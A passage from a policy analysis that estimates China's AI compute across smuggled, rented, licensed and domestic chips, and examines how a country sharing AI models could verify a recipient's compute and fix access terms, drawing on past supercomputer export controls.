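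The market reacted within days. Some sellers of Nvidia chips told cloud companies that they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese customers, which is stricter than both Nvidia's limit and the rule. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) says that thousands of B300s went up for sale, many originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers, and that rental prices for the chip fell about 7% in a month. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks paused related loans. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) puts the value of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion.

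This is good evidence that the rule has disrupted new supply, but weaker evidence that Chinese companies have lost compute, because existing contracts can run until February and some companies had reserved capacity in advance. Nanos and colleagues also point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

No public source counts the rented chips directly. Before the rule, renting was probably the fastest way for a developer to add compute, because the chips were already installed and the developer needed only a contract. It is also the easiest to reverse, because B loses the compute when the operator ends the contract, whereas a smuggled chip stays in B until it wears out.

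### Chips bought under licence

Licensed sales are the only route the provider controls directly. In January 2026 the United States eased its policy on selling China the H200, which has about the same processing power as the H100 but more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 on the same performance measure and have total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These limits include the H200 and AMD's MI325X but exclude the B300.

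The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders or divert manufacturing capacity from them. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use. The exporter must also list remote users from China and several other countries. A provider that sold chips on these terms would know how many it had sold, how powerful they were, and who was supposed to be using them.

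China has bought far fewer H200s than the rule could allow. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 have entered mainland China since the American government first permitted the sales in December 2025, less than a third of the number of chips Megaspeed alone imported. Bessent said in November that Chinese orders were few, so American supply does not seem to be the main limit.

If B changed its mind, however, this route could grow faster than any other. If American customers had received a million H200s, the volume limit would let half a million go to B. That would increase B's stock by half, and a factory already in production could supply the chips in months. The limit should stop rising as American customers move to newer chips, unless A changes the rule. A single document moved the policy from presumed denial to case-by-case review, so the rule could easily change again before a three-year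 agreement ends.

### Chips made at home

If B designs and makes its own chips, A has no sale to block or contract to end. China's main domestic supplier is Huawei, whose Ascend chips come largely from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each chip had matched an H100, the total would have been well under half of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, though that estimate covers several years.

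McGuire (2025), in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, compared total computing power instead of numbers of chips. He estimated Huawei's output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and expected it to fall to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. He also estimated that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and expected the ratio to reach seventeen by 2027. McGuire advocates tighter controls, and he made these forecasts before 2026 production figures for Chinese factories were available.

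A company's output can also rise while its share falls. If Nvidia's production grew 2.5-fold in a year while Huawei's fell from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's, Huawei would still make 25% more than the year before. The falling share is reassuring if A cares about its lead, but less so if A wants to keep B below a fixed level of capability.

Restrictions on chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, slow Chinese chip production. A Chinese designer could avoid the equipment restrictions by using a factory elsewhere, above all TSMC's in Taiwan. Factories that make advanced chips for outside designers already have to presume that the chips are meant for data centres, and therefore need a licence, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The November rule makes foreign factories harder to use by giving Chinese designers fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

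New factories take years to build, so home production is unlikely to surprise A in the first year of an agreement. But every restriction on the other routes gives B more reason to invest in its own factories, which it would keep after the agreement ended.

### What it adds up to

Epoch AI's figures give a rough total for China's AI compute. Alleged diversions of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents came to a quarter of what China had legally imported or made at home, so that legal stock was about 1.2 million at the end of 2025. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips brings the total in the country to about 1.9 million. Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that smuggled and rented chips together probably made up almost half of China's AI compute. If the proportion was the same a year earlier, China was also renting about 450,000, for a total of about 2.3 million. The figure for rented chips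 is especially rough because it is the difference between two uncertain numbers.

On these numbers, a provider that counted only legal and home-made chips would have missed almost half of the total. Suppose A makes the same mistake, and B has twice as many chips as A thinks. In the earlier example, where sharing doubles B's research labour, the uplift at σ = 0.5 rises from 9% to 17%, because B can test more of the extra ideas. At σ = 1, the uplift stays at 41%.

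The extra chips help B more than the shared model does. At σ = 0.5, they speed up its research by 71% even without sharing, which closes a twelve-month gap in about 17 months. Sharing the model as well cuts that to 12 months. These estimates assume that B devotes the same share of its undeclared chips to AI research as of its other chips, but many of the undeclared chips may be running chatbots. A therefore has good reason to worry about smuggling whether or not it signs, and much of the damage it might later blame on the bargain would have happened anyway.

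The effect of the extra chips also depends on how quickly everyone else is adding them. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

| Route | Estimated size | How fast it could grow | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by end of 2025, median 660,000 (Epoch AI) | Perhaps 500,000 a year at the 2026 rate of trade | Very little |
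| Rented abroad | Roughly 450,000 at end of 2025, very uncertain | Within weeks before November 2026; now slower above the licence threshold | What operators and licence applicants disclose |
| Bought under licence | About 40,000 H200s since December 2025 (Grunewald) | Within months, up to half of American shipments | Nearly everything at the point of sale |
| Made at home | At most 200,000 chips in 2025 (Kessler) | Over years, as factories expand | Some of it, from factories and equipment |
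| World, for comparison | All AI chips sold | Sales grow 2.5-fold a year (Epoch AI) | Mostly public |

Suppose B adds a total of 500,000 H100-equivalents a year through all four routes, while A's stock grows at the world rate. After three years B has 2.5 million and A has about 156 million, so B's stock has gone from a tenth of A's to less than a fiftieth. On these assumptions, smuggling on the recent scale would not threaten A's advantage in compute. But A would have to keep buying at that pace, and it might not if it wanted the bargain in order to slow down.

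The gap may grow even faster for inference. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than chip sales, largely because newer chips are much better at running them. B would miss most of that gain if it could get only H200s and domestic chips. Smuggled B300s would give it some of the gain, which is one reason a chip count that ignores type can mislead.

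The ceiling on B's abilities is much less secure than A's lead. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, after three years B's 2.5 million chips will do as much work as 39 million could at signing, almost four times what all of A's chips could do then. Over those three years, efficiency gains raise B's effective compute about sixteenfold, while the extra chips raise it only two and a half times. But A can follow efficiency gains in published research and in the models B releases, whereas the median estimate of smuggled chips could be too high or too low by a factor of more than two.

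## How far a recipient's compute can be measured

Before country A relies on country B's shortage of chips, it needs to know how many chips B owns, how many B rents abroad, how much of that compute goes to AI research, and how much useful work each chip does. Nobody has all four figures even for China, the most closely watched case. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question unanswered and approaches it in two ways, by adding up the chips China could have obtained and by working out how many its companies need to train and run their models.

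An agreement would let A ask B for the figures and then check them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research organisation RAND, divides the checking into two jobs. A has to confirm that B used its declared chips in the way it reports, and that B is not using any other large-scale compute, either in a known data centre or in one that A has never heard of. A country that wants to cheat will evade whichever check is weaker, so a strict check on declared chips does not make up for a weak search for hidden ones.

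### How small a cluster matters

The most detailed scheme is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no approval. Any group of connected chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility.

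The last limit follows from the first two. Sixteen H100s, running efficiently with 8-bit numbers, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. An unmonitored owner could therefore easily do small training runs, but a banned one would be impractical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own that many.

Some critics think the limit of 16 chips is far too low, but their disagreement is about the treaty's ceiling on training compute. By late 2025 the largest training runs had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Sixteen H100s working with 16-bit numbers at half their peak speed would need roughly 2,000 years to do that much, and even 64 chips with algorithms ten times better would need about 50 years. The treaty's ceiling, however, is 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times lower, and 64 chips using 8-bit numbers could reach it in six months. Scher and colleagues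 would rather stop too early, since nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, so they set the ceiling slightly below the compute that trained DeepSeek-V3.

The imaginary bargain caps B's training runs at 10^27 FLOP. If A cared only about that cap, it could ignore much larger clusters, because even with 8-bit numbers a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would take just over three years to reach it. But a hundred hidden clusters of 1,000 chips each would increase B's stock of chips by a tenth, and B could use all the extra chips for experiments. B might also exceed the cap by training one model across many of these clusters.

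Scher and colleagues judged how useful each method would be to foreign inspectors looking for clusters of different sizes. The table shows some of their judgments, which are not test results.

| Method | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
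| Physical inspection | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Somewhat useful | – | – |
| Power data | Very useful | – | – | – |
| Location software on the chip | – | – | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |

### Inventories and inspectors

A can start by comparing the chips B declares with the chips sellers report selling. Under the draft treaty, each country would register its clusters within 120 days, with locations and serial numbers, and update the list at least every 90 days. Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, so a few companies' records cover most of the supply. The comparison would reveal a legally bought chip that B left off its list. It would miss a chip whose sales records end in a third country, and it would be less reliable for chips made in B's own factories, because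 B controls those records. The sales records already exist, but a register shared between rival governments has only been proposed.

Outside investigators can fill part of the gap. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, combines Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, including purchases by universities. Such work identifies buyers and intermediaries better than it measures totals, and B could stop publishing the government records it uses.

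Inspection shows whether the declared chips are present. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier MIRI report, argues that inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that none left the building. American officials already visit some foreign buyers of controlled goods, but regular inspection of one state's AI data centres by another is still a proposal. Inspectors cannot visit a building they don't know about, and an owner with enough warning can move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, makes this objection to a bill in the US Congress that would accept "periodic" audits as proof of where exported chips are.

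The draft treaty tries to solve both problems with challenge inspections. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, and until then officials from other countries could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. However, the treaty's Executive Council has to approve each one by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own soil. A veto would look suspicious, and Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

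### Where the chips are

A could also have chips report their own location. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (October 2026), Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) about a study that compared five kinds of location check. The study required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and ping-based checks met all four criteria.

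In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because the owner can delay it, but it gives investigators a reason to look. In CSET's simulations of more than ten million scenarios, physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than pinging.

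*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Whether it would work across the industry is disputed. Nvidia's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements potentially infeasible in March 2026, but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool Nvidia announced in December 2025 could already show which country a customer's chips are in. As of mid-November 2026, Congress was still negotiating the bill as part of its annual defence legislation. The bill would give the government up to a year after passage to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and it permits mechanisms other than pinging.

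Pinging would do little to track the chips B already has. Scher and colleagues note that owners could decline to install the tracking software, and they doubt that the security of today's chips would withstand a determined state. B's own chips would carry such software only if B agreed to it. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), citing Reuters, reports that American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments. These devices can help catch smugglers, but they cannot provide a running count of B's chips.

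A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a server in Singapore could be running services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. If B rents chips abroad, even a perfect location check won't detect it, because the chips will be where they should be.

### What satellites and cloud records add

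Satellites can find large data centres without B's permission. Scher and colleagues say that a site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually has a large footprint, its own electrical substations and a clear heat signature. The largest sites use as much power as a small city, and their transmission lines are visible even in commercial images. A data centre could be hidden inside a converted aluminium smelter, which needs similar lines, so inspectors might have to visit smelters too. A site with 1,000 chips is much harder to spot because it would draw only about 1.4 megawatts, no more than many factories.

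Governments and researchers already use satellite images in this way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined a site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and found that company announcements did not always match activity on the ground. Images are therefore a useful check on declarations, but they show buildings and cooling equipment rather than chips. A 100-megawatt site could hold about 70,000 H100s, or newer chips that do much more work on the same power.

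For rented chips, the best evidence is in the cloud operators' records, because operators must track how many chips each customer uses and for how long in order to bill them. A could ask for these records without B's help, since the data centres are outside B. But the name on the bill may belong to a reseller or a shell company, and a customer can split its work among several operators. Under the American rule of November 2026, officials should get some of this information from licence applications, though only for data centres above the rule's size threshold. Broader oversight through cloud companies is still mostly a proposal, which Scher and colleagues list among the steps governments could take now.

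### What the chips are doing

Suppose A has found the chips. It still has to learn how much of their work is AI research, and Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to record what a chip does:

- Security features built into the chip could keep a log of the programs it runs.
- A network tap, a device on the cables between chips, could copy the traffic and check it against the work that B declared.
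- Sensors such as power meters could estimate the total amount of computing in a building. B's declared jobs would have to add up to that total, and a trusted computer would rerun parts of them to check that they were real.

The last approach is the easiest to fit to existing chips, but B could hide a small job within the margin of error. If the estimate were accurate to within 10%, B could conceal the work of up to 100,000 of its million chips. The other two approaches could in principle reveal even small jobs, but B would probably have to replace insecure chips or redesign the hardware around them.

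None of these systems is ready. Many chips already have some of the security features, but not the verification system that would use them. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around both the built-in features and the external devices until research makes substantial progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand secret cheating by a capable state. They knew of no significant progress in the year or more after that estimate appeared.

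A simpler measure is to connect the chips with slow cables. Training currently needs much faster links between chips than inference does, so slow cables would stop B from training large models but not from running finished ones, including for research. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is not doing forbidden work. This is a problem for the safeguard, because A wants to know how much compute goes to research agents and small experiments, and from outside, an agent planning an experiment looks much like one writing software for a hospital. If A hosts the shared model, A can read the queries but can't see the experiments that B runs on its own chips.

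### How much could stay hidden

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total compute. China also has roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents that it bought legally or made itself. Combined with that figure, Epoch AI's low and high estimates for smuggled chips give a smuggled share of from a fifth to well over half.

In the same proportions, a declared stock of one million chips in the imaginary bargain would really be between 1.2 and 2.3 million. In the earlier example, where B already has an open-weight model, B's research would then be 19% to 91% faster at σ = 0.5, and 11% to 53% faster at σ = 1, than A would expect from the declared chips.

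Even that range may be too narrow, since all such estimates start from detected smuggling. Feldgoise says it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of the trade is undetected. The known cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, so the total would be about 600,000 if 50% is undetected and about three million if 90% is.

B's government may not know either, because smugglers have no reason to report to it. The draft treaty would have governments buy chips or pay owners to place them in monitored buildings, which could reveal some of the hidden chips. Whistleblowers could reveal others. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to the Office of Sen. Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes close to ready, but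 the programmes' success would depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. B's government could choose loyal staff for a secret project, which would be harder for a commercial smuggling ring.

### Why a chip count says little about effective compute

Even an exact count would measure only B's physical compute. Effective compute also depends on efficiency, which comes from software, training data and the knowledge of the people who work with them. B can learn a better training method from a published paper or an engineer hired from elsewhere, and A cannot track that method through serial numbers or satellite images.

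The resulting uncertainty can be much larger than the error in the chip count. Most published estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency for large models lie between about twofold and tenfold. After three years, the same million chips would do the work of eight million at the lower rate and a billion at the higher one. This matters most to a provider that wants a ceiling on what B can build, because a provider that cares about its lead needs to know only how B's efficiency compares with the provider's own.

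Scher and colleagues acknowledge that new methods would weaken their treaty. They assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The largest cluster that inspectors could safely ignore would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and less than one after three years. Eventually, ordinary consumer computers would exceed that limit. A sudden advance could do more damage because it would come with little warning, and a new kind of AI that needed few chips would fall outside the scheme.

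Scher and colleagues' answer is to restrict the research itself, including work on better training methods, training across scattered sites and more efficient chips. Medium-sized training runs could use only methods from an approved list, and inspectors would check the code. They dislike this part of their plan but think it is necessary. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them. But they accept that a handful of researchers with ordinary hardware could escape notice. If B accepted these restrictions and A could enforce them, A would hardly need the compute safeguard, because B would no longer be doing the research that the shared model might speed up.

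A less drastic option is to measure efficiency indirectly. B could train a model under supervision with a fixed amount of compute, and A could test the result. The draft treaty's monitored runs would partly serve this purpose. But B could leave its best methods out of the test, so the result would give only a lower bound on B's efficiency. B's released models also give a lower bound if A knows how much compute went into them.

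### What inspection gives away

A learns the most from the methods that require the most access. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods partly by how much access they need from the suspected country. Some need little or none, but others need the country's approval, which B has good reasons to withhold.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2019 that this problem helps explain why arms control is so rare. Inspection must reveal enough to convince one side that the other is complying. But the same information can make the inspected side less safe, for example by showing where its weapons are or how weak they are. Sometimes the least inspection that would reassure one state is more than the other can safely allow. The two will then fail to agree even if both would prefer limits to an arms race.

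A data centre's location and contents are both sensitive. The draft treaty would give both the United States and China every country's chip register, including locations. Scher and colleagues favour concentrating chips in fewer places partly because this makes them easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable. B would therefore be giving A a list of targets. The list would also show A exactly how short of chips B was, and so how badly B needed the shared model.

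The most sensitive things inside the building are the weights, the training code, the users' data and any military work. Under the draft treaty, inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of a training site, and sensitive facilities could have more automated monitoring and less access for foreigners. But a forbidden project would be easiest to hide at a site that keeps inspectors out. In a shared building, a monitoring device meant for one tenant could also expose its neighbours. Lawfare describes Chinese and American companies competing for scarce data-centre space in Southeast Asia and warns that attackers can exploit vulnerabilities more easily where tenants share infrastructure.

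Baker and colleagues propose keeping the sensitive data away from the inspectors. Both countries would vet the monitoring devices, and a small computing cluster that both could guard would analyse the recordings. A would then learn whether B's declared work matched its chip use without seeing the code. This would keep a data centre's contents secret but not its location. It would also require hardware that both sides trust, since B could suspect A of using its device to spy, and A could suspect that a device from B gave false readings.

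Until such hardware exists, B is more likely to accept a count of the chips in its declared buildings than monitoring of what those chips do. From the count, A would learn the minimum number of chips B has, but not how much of their compute goes to AI research.

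## Access terms fixed in advance

Because a recipient's compute is so hard to measure, A may prefer that the two sides fix the terms of access at signing and keep them however much compute the recipient turns out to have.

### What the parties can fix

Take a smaller recipient than B. Country C has 10,000 H100-equivalents and wants a three-year agreement with A. The two could fix:

- which models C gets, whether one named model or whatever A's best model is at the time;
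- how much C can use them, counted in tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes), in money or in hours of chip time;
- whether A hosts the models or hands over the weights;
- which tasks A bars, such as AI research or distillation;
- how long access lasts, and whether C's own promises end on the same day. (The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 gave different limits different end dates.)

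In return, C promises not to train any model with more than 10^25 FLOP. All its chips together could do about three and a half times that much in a hundred days, so C is giving up training runs it could otherwise do.

The case for fixing access terms at signing is mostly practical. If A hosts the model, it can enforce the limits on use with its own meters and logs, without a chip register. Because C's access doesn't depend on how many chips it has, C doesn't have to tell a rival government where its data centres are, and it has no reason to hide chips to keep its access. A health ministry that builds a hospital system around the model knows what service it will get for three years. But fixed terms remove measurement disputes only over access, because C's promise about training still needs inspection.

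### Three years on the same chips

Suppose C buys no chips for three years. At the pooled efficiency rate of 0.92 a year, its chips will do e^(0.92 × 3), or about 16 times, as much work at the end as at the start. The range around that rate, 0.42 to 2.02, gives from 3.5 times to more than 400 times. If C also had 3,000 undeclared chips, equal to 30% of those A counted, the central figure would rise to about 20 times.

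| Efficiency growth rate | C's compute after three years, in today's H100-equivalents | What a run at the 10^25 cap would take today (FLOP) | Uplift at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (at signing) | 10,000 | 10^25 | 9% |
| 0.42 | 35,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 26% |
| 0.92 | 158,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 61% |
| 0.92, with 30% undeclared compute | 205,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 67% |
| 2.02 | 4.3 million | 4.3 × 10^27 | 98% |

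The last column reuses the earlier example, in which the shared model raises research labour to ten times the human level and the best open-weight model to five. It assumes that A always shares its latest model and that efficiency gains add to C's experiment compute in full. At σ = 0.5, scarce compute keeps the uplift small at first. Once compute is plentiful, C is short of researchers instead, and doubling its research labour nearly doubles its progress. At σ = 1, the uplift is 41% throughout. So the low value of σ that made the bargain look safe at signing gives A no lasting protection. (The exception is if only near-frontier experiments count, in which case the uplift would stay near its starting value.)

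The undeclared chips raise these totals by about as much as three and a half months of efficiency growth at the central rate, whereas the uncertainty in that rate changes the result more than a hundredfold. The chips are a bigger threat to the training cap, because 3,000 of them at a site unknown to inspectors could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in just over three months and one of twice that size in just over six.

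### Which terms hold

A token quota on one named, hosted model gives C the same amount of machine labour in the third year as in the first, however productive its own chips become. The quota also becomes safer for A, because open-weight models will probably match the named model within a year. By then the uplift will have disappeared, but so will C's reason for accepting the cap, with two years of the agreement left. A promise of A's best model at any given time would keep giving C a reason to accept the cap, but it would also produce the rising uplift shown in the table.

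A quota in chip time works less well than one in tokens. If A sets aside 1,000 H100s to run the named model for C, better software will get about 16 times as many tokens out of them by the end. A might be glad to let hospitals have the extra tokens, but a research laboratory could use them too.

Handing over the weights is the worst option. C's chips could run 16 times as many copies of the model at the end of the agreement as at the start, and C could keep running the model after the agreement ended because it would still have the weights.

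C's training cap loosens over time, as B's did. At the central rate, a training run at the cap in three years would be equivalent to a run today with more than twice the compute Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. To hold C at today's level of ability, the cap would have to fall to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP by then. A fixed limit on C's chips has the same problem. To keep its effective compute the same at the end of the agreement as at the start, C would have to give up all but about 630 of its 10,000 chips.

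A ban on certain tasks depends on whether A can recognise a forbidden task when C submits it, not on how much compute C has.

### Limits on exported computers

For decades, the United States and its allies tried to hold back other countries' computing by writing numerical limits into export rules. In *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for the US government, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) judged that these controls had been remarkably effective during the Cold War. The Western allies coordinated them through a committee, CoCom, and communist countries rarely acquired Western high-performance computers secretly. Supercomputers were easy to watch because they were large, rare and dependent on their makers for maintenance.

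In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main producers of supercomputers, agreed to control exports of the ten or so most powerful machines by name, plus any new machine that exceeded 100 million floating-point operations per second. In 1991 they replaced the list with a general limit of 195 Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials calculated a computer's Mtops from its hardware alone, because CoCom's members did not want a measure that depended on software.

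The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) already called fixed limits obsolete. Experts expected desktop computers to pass the old level of 100 million operations that year, which would have raised the number of sites to police from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces how often the government then raised the limit. The figures below for 1996 onward are for civilian buyers in a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia and India.

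| Date | Limit (Mtops) | Multiple of the previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | – |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in under eleven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. In the central case, C grows faster, at 2.5-fold a year, so a fixed limit on C would go out of date sooner than these limits did. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer reached 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, at least thirty times the level that defined a supercomputer in 1991.

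According to Goodman and colleagues, a useful limit had to be above the power of machines too common to control and below the power needed for military work worth preventing. In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. One group of military applications began at around 7,000 Mtops, and another, which included battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at around 10,000. They expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade, so a limit low enough to block either group would soon be unenforceable.

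Goodman and colleagues also saw that the applications would need less computing power over time. A breakthrough in algorithms could sharply reduce what a given application required, and people often claimed that scientists with poor hardware compensated with better methods. Goodman and colleagues could not test that claim for Russia or China, but if it was true, a limit on hardware gave the targeted countries a reason to improve their software, and C would have the same reason.

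Their study was a key element in the decision to relax the controls in 1996, according to *Export Controls*, a 1998 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. A follow-up study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), found that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than in the past.

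### Civilian buyers and clustered machines

The 1996 rules set a lower limit, 2,000 Mtops, for military buyers in the same countries, which made them partly a ban on certain uses. Exporters had to determine whether each buyer was civilian or military, which was often hard in China. McLoughlin and Fergusson recount that a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun computer to a Chinese military research institute in 1997 without a licence. Russia reportedly evaded the rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for the laboratory where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. The Clinton administration dropped the civilian-military distinction in 2000.

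A could more easily enforce a ban on AI research if it hosted the model, because it could read C's queries. If A hands over the weights, it will know as little about their use as the American exporters knew about a computer's use once it had left the warehouse.

The old limits had another, even more damaging weakness. They applied to one machine at a time, so anyone could link ordinary computers into a cluster and build a more powerful system from parts that needed no licence. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues gave clusters little weight because the technology was immature, though they urged the government to study it. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 Mtops from readily available components, against a limit of 28,000. One cluster was at a research centre in India, a country subject to the limit. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons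 laboratory told GAO that the expertise to build clusters was available worldwide, although running one took more skill than building it.

GAO called the system ineffective. It believed that raising the limit to 70,000 would not have helped because Mtops had become an invalid measure. Mtops relied mostly on a processor's clock speed and left out how fast the machine could fetch data from memory, so two equally powerful computers could get different ratings. A government advisory committee had examined three alternative measures, but none solved the problem of clusters.

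GAO also criticised how the government chose each new limit. In August 2000 the government set the limit at 28,000 Mtops, mainly because officials expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 to be widely available within months. The President's report to Congress covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to that level and didn't assess how any of them would affect American security.

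In December 2005 the international group that had succeeded CoCom adopted a new unit, the weighted teraflop (a trillion operations a second, adjusted for the type of computer). Governments still had to decide how often to raise the limit.

C's training cap is open to the same kind of evasion as the old limits. The cap applies to each run separately, as the old limits applied to each machine, so C could split its work across many runs below the cap and combine the results.

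### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped most countries' imports of advanced chips between 2025 and 2027 at a combined processing performance of 790 million units each. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) converts this to about 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. Eighteen places, including Britain, Japan and the United States, were exempt, and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, still faced a presumption of denial.

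The caps could rise only in ways the rule had laid down. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that a country's cap could double if its government gave suitable security assurances. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) adds that companies with approved data centres would get their own allowances, which would not count against the country's cap. These allowances were to rise on a set schedule.

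A cap on a country's total imports was better designed than the old limits on single machines, because nobody could evade it by clustering smaller machines. It also measured processing performance instead of counting chips, so the newer the chips a country bought, the fewer it could import. One gap was an exception for small orders, which let a single buyer import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Enough such buyers together could have imported a lot of compute.

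The caps did not account for better software, however. At the central rate, 50,000 H100s would do as much work after three years as 790,000 could at the start. BIS said the three-year plan would "give predictability to industry", but declined to set caps for later years because the technology and the security situation were changing.

A separate part of the rule restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, but exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model. As open models improved, more closed ones would have become exempt without anyone amending the rule. A could borrow this idea by promising C a model that stays a fixed number of points ahead of the best open-weight one. That would keep C interested and limit the model's lead over open ones, but at σ = 0.5 the uplift from the same lead would still grow as C got more out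 of its compute.

The caps never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls* (2025). The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries, and promised a replacement. The three-year plan had lasted four months, which shows how little predictability a fixed term provides when one government can withdraw it alone. The case provides no evidence about whether better software would have outgrown the caps.

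### Shorter terms, expiry dates and reviews

The simplest remedy is a shorter agreement. In one year, C's effective compute grows 2.5-fold at the central rate (range 1.5 to 7.5) instead of 16-fold, and at σ = 0.5 the uplift reaches 20% instead of 61%. But a ministry is unlikely to build a hospital system around a service that may end in twelve months. Each renewal also gives both sides a chance to demand more. And when A ends access, it can't take back the answers C has collected or the methods it has learned.

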